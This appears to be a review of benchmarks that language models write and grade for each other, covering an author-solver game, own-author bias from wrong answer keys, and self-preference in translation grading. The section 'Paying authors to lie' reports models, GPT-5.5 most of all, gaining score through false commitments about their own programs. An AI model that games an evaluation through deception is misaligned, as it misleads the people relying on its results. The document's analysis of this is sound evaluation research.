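Han and colleagues tested eleven models from five companies in two versions of the game. In one, the models wrote questions in ordinary language, and in the other, they wrote a short Python program that returns 0 or 1 and committed to one of those values. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds, and every model wrote one question per round, for a total of 2,200 questions and 11,000 answers per version. In each round, the experimenters put the author rewards and solver losses on a common scale, averaged the two for each model, and added the result to its total.

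GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. In the program version, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 3.1 points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). In the question version, their scores did not differ significantly.

The ranking agrees well with tests written by people. Its rank correlation with an average of other benchmarks is 0.94. Correlations with individual tests range from 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of everyday language understanding, to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation is 0.91 for GPQA Diamond, 0.90 for Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.70 for the AIME mathematics competition.

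### Paying authors to lie

In the program version, a computer can check whether a commitment matches what the program returns. Commitments matched in 87% of cases. The other 13% were false and earned 2.4 times as much author reward on average, which amounted to about a quarter of all author rewards. The share of false commitments did not change as the rounds went on.

GPT-5.5, the overall winner, was also the least honest author. Its commitments were false 41% of the time, according to arxiviq, and it alternated between true and false commitments on the same kind of program. Some solvers worked out the program's output and answered as if the commitment matched it. Others answered as if the commitment were a trick, and this disagreement raised GPT-5.5's score.

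Suppose a solver works out exactly what one of GPT-5.5's programs returns, and knows that GPT-5.5 lies 41% of the time but not when. Its best report is a 59% chance that the commitment matches the output, which gives an expected loss of 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. A solver that reports 0.5 without reading the program loses 0.25, so understanding the program reduces the expected loss by only 0.008. A solver that understands the program but trusts GPT-5.5 completely has an expected loss of 0.41. Against Claude Opus 4.8, which was honest 97.5% of the time, understanding the program would cut the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.024.

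So the solver score measures reasoning about the question only to the extent that authors are honest. Otherwise, it measures how well a solver predicts the author. If every solver could trace the program mentally and knew GPT-5.5's record, all of them would report 59% and lying would gain the author nothing, just as with the number that only the author knows. These solvers evidently fell short of that.

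It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's lead came from lying. It may have written better programs anyway, and it produced nearly three in ten of all false commitments, so its skill as an author inflates the 2.4. Comparing its rewards for true and false commitments would give a cleaner estimate, because it used the same template for both. The experimenters already run every program, so they could also ask solvers what each one returns and score the answers against the actual output.

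### Does separating others take general ability?

Han and colleagues would count predicting the author as part of the test. They argue that an author can separate a group of solvers only by understanding their abilities and intentions, and that this should correlate with general intelligence. The high correlations partly support this argument.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a counterexample. It had the third-lowest solver loss in the program version but came fifth overall, because its programs were so easy to follow that the solvers agreed. It put comments in 92% of them and often explained the computation step by step. This looks more like a habit of being helpful than a lack of ability, and a different prompt might well change it.

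The correlations are also weaker evidence for the author half of the score than they seem, because they describe the combined score, and half of that comes from answering questions, as in any ordinary test. Correlations for the author rewards alone would test the argument directly. The eleven models also differ so much in ability, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, that almost any test of ability would put them in roughly the right order. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.70 with AIME is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9.

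The models also played at their lowest reasoning setting, or with no reasoning, to save money. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly this way but did better in a follow-up that let all eleven models reason first. In that follow-up, the score correlated at 0.95 with a general factor extracted from the other benchmarks, as strongly as any single benchmark did.

But the follow-up also told solvers who had written each question, and some solvers' notes show that they used the extra reasoning to consider the author's past answers. One author, Dave, repeatedly wrote questions about whether the current year was 2025 and committed to "yes", then later did the same for 2026. Kimi K2.7 used this pattern to report a probability of 1 for "yes", regardless of the actual year. Erin had once committed to "no" on whether 2 + 2 equals 4, so Qwen3.7 Max treated Erin's answers as unpredictable and reported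 0.5. Both reports were good strategy under the game's rules, but neither required working out the answer to the question.

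## Silencer: measuring a model's advantage on its own questions

In the two small matrices from 2025, models seemed to do slightly better on problems they had written themselves, but most later experiments left the diagonal empty. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage directly in *Silencer*. They had seven models each generate a benchmark, gave every benchmark to all seven, and compared the results with the same models' scores on tests written by people. They split the advantage into three causes, of which wrong answer keys were by far the largest.

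### How the models wrote their tests

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Each model wrote 50 questions for every subject in two human-written tests. MATH covers seven subjects in competition mathematics, and the version of MMLU-Pro used here covers 13 academic subjects, so each model wrote 350 mathematics questions and 650 on what the paper calls language understanding.

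They wrote the questions with BenchMaker, a method that largely the same group describes in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The author gets a description of the skill to test but none of the human questions, and works through four steps:

1. It lists attributes such as topic, and each new question gets a random selection of them.
2. It writes five candidate questions, checking itself as it goes, and the program keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples it was shown.
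3. It answers its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from its answer key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one.
4. The share of its attempts that disagree with the key becomes the question's difficulty label. The author then sees some of the hardest questions so far and tries to write a harder one.

The last step uses the author's errors because models are poor at judging difficulty directly. On language understanding, the difficulty scores that a model gave its questions correlated at only 0.089 with how hard other models found them, while its own error rate correlated at 0.415.

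The third and fourth steps have opposite effects on the own-author advantage. The third bases the answer key on the answer the author usually gives, while the fourth steers the author towards questions it answers inconsistently.

One sample question asks for the smallest positive integer that is divisible by 6, 10 and 15 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The answer key correctly gives 30. But when the BenchMaker team checked 80 questions by hand, they found three with wrong keys and three that were confusing. In *Silencer*, OpenAI's o3-mini judged 87.7% of the mathematics keys correct.

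### Two formulas

Since some benchmarks are harder than others, Yuan and colleagues first divide a model's success rate by the average for a set of reference models:

relative performance = model's success rate / average success rate of the reference models

The bias of a model on some author's benchmark is then

bias = relative performance on that benchmark − relative performance on the human-written test

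On the diagonal, this is the own-author advantage, which averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on a benchmark, a model with an advantage of 0.103 scores about 66% on its own version. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of advantage in translation tests.

In this first experiment, the seven models that wrote the tests were also the reference models, so their relative performances on any one test, including the human test, must average exactly 1. The average own-author advantage is therefore the average relative performance on the diagonal minus 1. The human scores don't affect this average, only how the advantage divides among the individual models.

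The arrangement also makes the advantage look a little smaller, because a model's high score on its own questions raises the average it is compared with. Against the other six models alone, the figures would be about 0.12 and 0.07. In later experiments in the same paper, with reference models drawn from a pool of sixteen, they were 0.121 and 0.080.

### When difficulty looks like bias

Dividing by an average does not fully correct for difficulty. Suppose a model is one logit more able than the reference model and has no advantage on its own questions.

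| | Abler model | Reference model | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 95% | 88% | 1.08 | 1 |
| Hard items | 27% | 12% | 2.26 | 1 |

If the human test has the easy items and the model writes the hard ones, the formula gives a bias of about 1.2, more than ten times the reported average. A model one logit weaker than the reference would seem biased against its own questions, because its ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.40. Subtracting log-odds instead of dividing success rates gives a bias of zero in both cases.

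How much this matters depends on how closely the generated tests match the human ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found that model-written versions of two reading tests were often valid but easier for models than the originals. BenchMaker pushes for harder questions, which seems to close most of that gap. On the hardest part of each mathematics test, models failed 65.0% of GPT-4o mini's questions and 65.2% of the human ones. The match is worse for commonsense reasoning, where they failed 63.4% of GPT-4o mini's questions and 48.1% of the human ones.

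The average advantage is more reliable than any single model's figure. If all seven authors write equally hard tests, the errors for strong and weak models cancel exactly, however much those tests differ from MATH. The errors don't cancel if stronger models write harder tests, as they tended to in the two duel experiments. Suppose half the models are half a logit above average and write tests with an average score of 50%, while the other half are half a logit below average and write tests with an average score of 74%. The formula then gives an average own-author advantage of 0.06 when there is none, an error as large as the whole effect reported for language understanding.

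Raw gaps can mislead in grading too, as with the OpenAI graders in *League of LLMs*, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns about this more generally. One remedy is to estimate all the effects together. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) used a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression, to confirm a bias in model-written tests of search engines. Yuan and colleagues could fit a similar model on the log-odds scale, with the human questions as anchor items.

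### Separating style, topic and wrong keys

To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues started from the human test and swapped one component at a time. They could not afford human annotators for so many generated questions, so they used o3-mini to rewrite and answer them.

| Component | Test that the model takes | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human questions, reworded by the model | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
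| Topic | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong keys | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Sum of the three | | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Advantage on its own benchmark | | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the sum of the estimated effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are not shares of the actual advantage, because the sum exceeds it by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. The causes may overlap, since a model can gain only one correct answer from a question that is familiar in both topic and style. The experiment on answer keys may also overestimate their effect, because a model probably makes more mistakes when it answers a question it didn't write than when it writes a question around an answer it already has.

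The two smaller effects, style and topic, are also uncertain. A success rate of 70% on 350 questions has a standard error of 2.4 points, or 0.035 in relative terms, and averaging over seven models reduces that to about 0.013. If the swapped tests had 350 questions each, the style and topic effects are less than two standard errors from zero in mathematics and less than one in language understanding. The real error for style is probably smaller, because rewording keeps the same questions. The effect of wrong answer keys is several times its standard error in both subjects.

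The topic experiment also helps with the difficulty problem, because it is the only one of the three that replaces the questions themselves, so any distortion from mismatched difficulty should show up there. Topic and difficulty together came to only 0.025 and 0.008, so the ratio formula probably distorted the averages only slightly. This isn't conclusive, because BenchMaker steers authors towards their own weaknesses, which could hide a distortion in the other direction. Mistakes by o3-mini could matter too, particularly if the two other OpenAI models share them.

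### Why a wrong key favours its author

A model that puts a wrong answer in the key will often make the same mistake as a solver, and the mistake is then marked correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that this helps the model on average. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), two independent attempts agree with probability Σ p(y)². Two different models agree with probability Σ p(y) q(y). Averaged over all pairs of models, the first probability exceeds the second by half the average of Σ (p(y) − q(y))², which can't be negative.

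The result holds for the average but not for every model, because an inconsistent model can do better on a consistent model's key than on its own. For example, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but it matches 60% of the time when the key comes from a model that always answers A.

The BenchMaker paper had argued that wrong keys do not affect which of two models comes out ahead. Its derivation assumes that both models match a wrong key equally often. Without that assumption, if a fraction K of the keys is wrong, the observed lead of A over B is

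(1 − K) × (lead on questions with correct keys) + K × (A's match rate on wrong keys − B's match rate)

Suppose A wrote the test and 12.3% of its answer keys are wrong. If A matches 60% of the wrong keys and B matches 30%, A gains a false lead of 3.7 points. If both matched them at the same rate, the second term would be zero and the wrong keys would only shrink the true lead.

Other solvers also match wrong keys far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-choice questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models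 regardless of company.

A wrong answer key also distorts cells off the diagonal. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's best model as a key and marked the other models against it. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company, because they shared its mistakes. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers that differed from the key. *The Token Games*, which checks answers by running code instead of using the question author's key, found no advantage for models from the same company, as one would expect if that advantage comes mainly from sharing the key's mistakes.

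If wrong keys are the main cause, the advantage should shrink as authors make fewer mistakes. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites a consistent earlier finding that smaller models were biased towards data they had generated and larger ones were not. Today's best models would rarely get the key wrong on questions like the one about 6, 10 and 15. But an author that keeps writing harder questions will approach the point where its own answers become unreliable.

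### Models that had seen the human test

Compared with the other models, some did worse on almost every generated benchmark than on the human test. Yuan and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that the human test's questions had been in these models' training data. They applied ConStat, which predicts a model's score on one test from many models' results on comparable tests. Of the seven models, it flagged QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in both mathematics and language understanding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding only.

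Contamination raises a model's baseline and so hides its own-author advantage. Suppose six models score 70% on the human test, and a seventh scores 90% instead of 80% because it has seen the questions. Its relative performance rises from 1.12 to 1.24, which lowers its measured advantage by 0.115, more than the average effect in mathematics. The measured advantage of each of the other six rises by 0.019. The total doesn't change, for the reason given above, so contamination can't explain the average of 0.103, but it does make the figures for individual models unreliable.

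Errors in the answer keys could produce a similar pattern without any contamination. Stronger models lose marks when weaker models write the key, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so they would look relatively better on the human test, where the key is sound. Regrading all the generated benchmarks with a more reliable key would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Four remedies

*Silencer* is also what the group calls its method for reducing the advantage. Three of its steps work on single questions: each author draws its topics from a list pooled from all the authors, a randomly chosen author rewords each question, and the original author reconsiders its answer key after reading the other models' answers and reasoning. The fourth step combines the authors' questions into one test without increasing its size, and gives some authors a larger share than others.

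The reported gain in correlation with human-written tests, from 0.655 to 0.833, is an average over six settings, which combine three subjects (the third is commonsense reasoning) with two generators, BenchMaker and the simpler AttrPrompt. Over the same settings, a model's advantage on its own questions fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. Results for the separate steps exist only for BenchMaker, and the table averages them over the three subjects.

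| Version of the test | Own-author advantage | Correlation with the human test |
|---|---|---|
| One author, no remedy | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.100 | 0.712 |
| Rewording only | 0.098 | 0.710 |
| Key correction only | 0.090 | 0.731 |
| All three | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| All three, equal shares from each author | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| All three, weighted shares | 0.007 | 0.863 |

Mixing the authors' questions in equal shares provides 60% of the gain in correlation and about two thirds of the fall in the own-author advantage. Together, the three steps that work on single questions provide about a fifth of each change. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for pooling the untreated questions, so a plain mixture might do nearly as well as the full method, which uses about 30% more tokens.

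Pooling reduces a model's advantage largely because each model writes a smaller share of the test, a third with three authors and a seventh with seven. The advantage in an equal mixture fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven. Every author still has some advantage on its own questions. This hardly affects comparisons between authors, since all of them benefit, but it puts a model that wrote none of the questions at a slight disadvantage.

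To set the weights, the program starts with equal ones and calculates how every model performs on the mixture of benchmarks. It then correlates the results on each author's benchmark with the results on the mixture, gives more weight to authors whose benchmarks correlate more strongly, and repeats until the weights settle. This needs no human test. Authors with larger measured advantages on their own benchmarks tended to get lower weights, with a correlation of 0.83 between the advantage and the reciprocal of the weight. But because each benchmark is compared with the mixture itself, if most authors share a bias, the calculation gives less weight to an author that doesn't.

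Even the best correlations here are lower than the 0.93 to 0.97 that the BenchMaker paper reports for single-author tests. Those tests had 500 questions per branch instead of 50. The paper also compared 21 models, from small, old ones to GPT-4o's contemporaries, and a wide range of ability raises such correlations. If as many models were trained on the human-written tests as ConStat suggests, those tests are also an imperfect standard.

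### Correcting keys with other models' answers

Although wrong keys are the largest cause of the advantage, correcting them in mathematics reduced it by only 8%, from 0.121 to 0.111. Rewording reduced it more, to 0.107. Correction probably had little effect because it fixed few keys. By o3-mini's judgement, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so the number of wrong keys fell by about an eighth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys improved most, from 83.3% to 88.4% correct, while Gemini's got slightly worse.

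The author makes the final decision about its own key, which may limit the improvement. Letting the other models outvote it would not necessarily help much, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth, if the average correlation between their errors is r, is

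k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. How two sentences relate is partly a matter of opinion, so panels may do better on mathematics.

Choosing models from different developers is of limited help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but different-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the activations, different-family pairs did slightly worse. How often two models err together also depends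 on how often each errs, and a partner from another family may be less accurate.

Voting among models cannot correct an error that they all make. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. All 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That is surprisingly many for models this strong on competition problems from before 2022, and some of the 17 may be due to errors in the human answer key or the automatic marking. If so, people or a program would have to check whether the models or the key were wrong.

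## Translation tests written by the models being compared

In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues found that wrong answer keys caused most of the advantage models had on tests they wrote themselves. Translation tests have no answer key, because a text can have many good translations, so an advantage on them needs another explanation. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich looked for one in the September 2025 translation study mentioned in the last section.

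The experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for every language direction, and all three models translated every text. In one version of the experiment, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations. The main results concern translation into English from languages with little text online, such as Bemba (spoken mainly in Zambia) and Aymara (spoken in the Andes).

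### Three jobs that can be separated

In translation, a model can write the texts, translate them, grade the translations, or do any combination of these. Researchers can hand one job to someone else and leave the others alone, which gives three conditions:

| Condition | Who writes the texts | Who scores the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship alone | The model | MetricX-QE |
| Grading alone | People (the FLORES-200 collection) | The model |
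| Both | The model | The model |

MetricX-QE is a separate program that predicts a translation's quality from the original and the translation, without a reference translation to compare.

The prompts came from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for having models write and grade tests. Each prompt set a random topic, subtopic, length and style to keep the texts varied. Graders saw one translation at a time, explained their verdict and gave a grade from 1 to 6.

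The researchers then ranked the three translators from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

bias = model's mean rank on its own test − its mean rank on the other two models' tests

A negative bias means that a model ranks better on its own test. The mean ranks below are for translation from Bemba into English, when each model both writes and grades a test.

| Mean rank | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
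| Gemini's test | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| GPT-4.1's test | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.93 |
| Claude's test | 1.70 | 1.54 | 1.17 |

For Gemini, the bias is 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70)/2 = −0.61. It is about −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and −0.62 for Claude.

Every model comes first on its own test, and in each case its 95% interval doesn't overlap with those of its rivals. In the six off-diagonal cells, GPT-4.1 beats Claude on Gemini's test, Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 beats Gemini on Claude's. Together these results rank GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude last, but Gemini's and Claude's scores on their own tests contradict that order. The order could still be wrong, because it relies on agreement between the models' tests as a substitute for the judgement of people who read Bemba.

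Ranks avoid one problem with the formula in *Silencer*, because a text that is hard for all three translators doesn't change their order. Ties do affect ranks, though. Without ties, the three ranks on a test would add up to 6, but on Gemini's test they add up to 3.85. Translations often tied because there were only six grades, and tied translations evidently share the better rank. All three models, including Gemini, therefore get better ranks on Gemini's test. Measuring each rank relative to the average rank on the same test changes the three biases to −0.39, −0.36 and −0.67. Their average stays at −0.47, so ties don't distort the overall effect, but they make GPT-4.1's raw figure too small and Gemini's too large.

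### How much comes from writing and how much from grading

For translation into English, the three conditions gave these biases:

| Condition | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship alone | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.152 |
| Grading alone | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.349 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.368 |

A model's rank is one plus the number of rivals ahead of it. A bias of −0.124 therefore means that each of Gemini's two rivals beats it about 6 percentage points less often on Gemini's texts than on other models' texts. The difference is 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. When the models also grade, it rises to 13 points for Gemini, 15 for GPT-4.1 and 28 for Claude.

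Only Claude's results clearly fit the researchers' conclusion that the two sources of bias amplify each other. Adding grading to authorship increased the bias for all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced less bias than grading alone. The researchers caution that the grading-alone figures come from different texts and aren't directly comparable. MetricX-QE's scores are also probably much finer than six grades and so rarely tie, which puts the authorship figures on a slightly different scale. Even so, grading looks like the larger source of bias.

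Another weakness of the authorship figures is that one model's gain in rank is another's loss. Suppose three models are equally good, but two of them each always rank first on their own test. The third, which has no advantage on any test, ranks 2 on average on its own test and 2.5 on the others, so the formula gives it a bias of −0.5.

If there are no ties and each model's gain comes equally at the expense of both rivals, a rough correction shrinks the authorship biases to about −0.06 for Gemini, −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and −0.02 for Claude. With 200 texts, the bias in a single language has a standard error of about 0.07, and averaging over languages reduces that only somewhat. The evidence that authorship alone helps is therefore fairly good for GPT-4.1 and weak for the other two. Comparing more models would help, because each model's gain would be spread over more rivals.

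### Why graders might prefer their own translations

The grading bias also appears in widely used languages. In *FiRE* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B compared translations from English and Russian into Chinese, and each favoured its own, contrary to the preferences of human annotators. *FiRE* suggests that models see a lot of their own text late in training and come to favour wording they would have produced themselves.

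A simpler explanation is that the graders can't tell which translation is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using cases where the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the grader's answer with an equally poor one from a third model and asked the grader to choose again. A grader that picks the third model's answer about as often as its own is judging that question badly, not favoring itself. They estimate that this kind of uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier work.

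Such uncertainty can't fully explain the Bemba results. A grader that guessed would give all three translators about the same mean rank, but each grader put its own translations clearly first. Repeated misunderstanding is a better explanation. A model that misreads a Bemba word while translating will probably misread it again while grading, so its own mistake will look correct, much as it would with a wrong answer key. This is consistent with *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), where graders kept favouring their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they did badly.

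Translating a text into another language and back reduces the grading bias, because the grader doesn't have to judge the foreign text. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three graders from different companies compared the results with the original English. They found only a small self-preference, mostly in one grader. But each model translates its own text back into English, which may introduce an authorship bias. If a model uses a Bemba word wrongly in the first translation, it may well recover the intended meaning when it translates back, although a Bemba speaker would not.

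### Do the texts carry their author's style?

The Google and ETH Zurich researchers attribute the authorship bias mainly to style. They compared texts using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of characters two texts share. In the low-resource languages, texts by one model resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when their topics differed.

The models also differed in how varied their vocabulary was, as measured by the type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Average ratios for any two models were between 0.66 and 1.49 standard deviations apart, and all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human texts from FLORES-200. This last difference may be exaggerated, because FLORES-200 consists of single sentences and the ratio falls as texts get longer and common words recur.

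Some of the texts were degenerate, which the researchers defined as repeating a four-word sequence at least ten times. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated the word *lurawinak* more than fifty times. When Gemini translated this text, it dropped the repetition and ended the sentence with "various other activities".

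The researchers see such repairs as a sign that a model copes better with its own flaws, but the effect is small. Going by their percentages, Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 degenerate texts, GPT-4.1 from 8 and Claude from 5. Even if every extra repair put Gemini ahead of a rival, its mean rank over all 400 texts would improve by only about 0.03. It also isn't obvious that a repaired translation should score higher, since it is less faithful to the source. Claude wrote no degenerate texts and had the largest bias when it did both jobs, so repetition can't be the general cause.

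The source texts also became easier for the model that wrote them when the researchers asked for a reference translation in the same answer. Perhaps the model chose Bemba sentences it already knew how to translate into English. Variety of vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this, because the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.11 with those instructions.

### Selecting more varied texts

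If the bias arises because a model's texts are too similar, a more varied test should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 most similar to the rest, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. They recalculated the bias on each set for translation from Aymara and Bemba into English, with each model both writing the test and grading it.

| Texts selected | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
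|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 | −0.455 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 | −0.405 |
| Least alike | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 | −0.372 |

Choosing the most varied texts instead of random ones reduced the average bias by only 8%. Nearly all of that reduction came from Gemini, and GPT-4.1's bias didn't fall. Gemini also wrote most of the degenerate texts, so its bias may have fallen because the selection dropped some of them. Removing those texts before the selection would show whether variety itself reduces bias.

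The researchers report that the difference between the most and least similar texts is statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. The result for Claude is surprising because its difference is only 0.085, and judging by their intervals for the full test, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 50 texts would be at least 0.06.

Similarity between texts thus seems to be a minor cause of the bias in the full test. It could still cause a larger share of the bias due to authorship, because these figures also include the models' own grading, and more varied texts can't correct a grader's bias toward its own translations.

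### The advantage disappears when the source is English

The bias almost disappeared when the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara. When each model both wrote and graded, the six values ranged from −0.145 to +0.138 and averaged +0.01. The researchers point out that the models write much more alike in English. Claude's English texts scored 36.9 for similarity to each other, 36.8 for similarity to Gemini's, and 36.5 for similarity to GPT-4.1's.

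But the grading bias on human-written texts also disappeared in this direction, and the author's style can't explain that. The graders now had to assess Bemba and Aymara instead of English, so perhaps they could no longer recognise wording like their own, or their grades became too noisy to show a preference. Changing the direction alters the texts, the translations and the grading all at once, so it is weaker evidence for an effect of style than it first appears.

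*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test based on invented patient records, isolates the effect of style much better. Kimi 2.5 wrote the original records, and GPT-5.3 reworded those of 100 patients without changing the diagnoses, findings or laboratory values, so the correct answers stayed the same. If familiar wording helped, GPT-5.3's score should have risen relative to Kimi's.

| Change in score after GPT-5.3's rewrite | Diagnosis | Summary | Finding passages | Imaging |
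|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT-5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM-5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |

GPT-5.3 fell by an average of 0.02 relative to Kimi. Each cell has only 48 to 135 items, so the test could have missed a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely. Kimi also helped extract the medical facts behind the answers, and those facts stayed the same, so the test can't detect any advantage Kimi might get from the answers themselves.

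The result for code is similar. *DevBench* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write 684 programming items. It found no evidence that models did better on items written by a model from their own family, using a logistic regression that controlled for the solver, the author's family, the programming language and the type of task.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that none of four model families came first on the test it had written, which asked solvers to spot anomalies in a text. This is weaker evidence, because with four families of equal ability and no own-author advantage, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none came first on its own test. The study's bias index compares raw accuracies, so an own-author advantage could offset a family's lower ability and leave the index near zero.

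The Google and ETH Zurich researchers found self-preference outside translation. They had the three models write, answer and grade open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. One of the English questions was about "what unseen current shapes the City's final line". The current could be the Thames or the flow of money through London. A model that tends towards one reading will probably choose it both when answering and when grading. Vague questions may therefore favour the model that wrote them, even in fluent English, whereas the medical and programming items leave less room for interpretation.

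### Languages where the models rarely fail

The researchers chose low- and medium-resource languages because the best models translate high-resource languages almost perfectly. From Chinese into English, each model again got the highest grade on its own test, but the margins were tiny. On Claude's test, Claude averaged 5.63 out of 6, Gemini 5.58 and GPT-4.1 5.54. On the other two tests, all the averages were between 5.98 and 6.00. With scores this close to the maximum, the tests could hardly show a large bias.

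The effect sizes in Bemba and Aymara therefore don't carry over to other languages, and they may not last in these two. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely follows a language's share of the web text used for training, but that the gap between languages is smaller in newer models. As models make fewer mistakes in Bemba, they will have fewer private errors to recognise.

Some of what makes a text hard to translate is common to all translators. In a companion study, *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly revised texts to make them harder for one translation system. The revised texts were also harder for other systems and in other target languages.

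### Ranking models that wrote none of the texts

The three models' tests agreed much more closely on models that had not written any of them. For Bemba, Gemma 3 27B came first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third on all three tests. The largest disagreement was over Qwen, which ranked about a quarter of a place lower on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, but Gemma's mean rank was 1.13 on Gemini's test and 1.11 on GPT-4.1's, so there is no sign that Gemini's test favoured it. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen differ a lot in strength, which makes their order easy to find.

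Pombal and colleagues made a stricter check by comparing their results with human judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and graded translation tests for eleven language pairs, with up to seven systems in each. Its ranking agreed with professional translators' ranking on 79% of the 143 pairs of systems. An automatic ranking based on standard translation metrics and human-written texts agreed with the translators' on 82%. So one model can write and grade a translation test nearly as useful as a professionally written one, at least for ranking other systems.

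## Questions kept because a particular model failed them

A test can work against a particular model because of how the experimenters chose the questions. A common way to build a hard test, known as adversarial filtering, is to generate many candidate questions, run a model on them and keep the ones it fails. Every other model then takes a test built around that model's weaknesses. *The Token Games* used a milder method, in which the models writing puzzles adjusted them to an opponent's earlier results. The rewriting stage in *MathDuels* made problems harder without using any solver's failures.

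### Bad luck and lasting gaps

Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions is half easy and half hard, and models A and B each solve 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The experimenters run A once and keep the questions it fails, about 25 easy ones and 275 hard ones.

A's recorded score on these 300 questions is 0%, because the experimenters kept nothing else. B's expected score is

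(25 × 0.95 + 275 × 0.45) / 300 = 49%

The filter made the test harder, since B's score drops from 70% to 49%. But if A failed the kept questions by chance, it would also score 49% on a fresh run, and its 0% would come entirely from using the same run both to select the questions and to score A.

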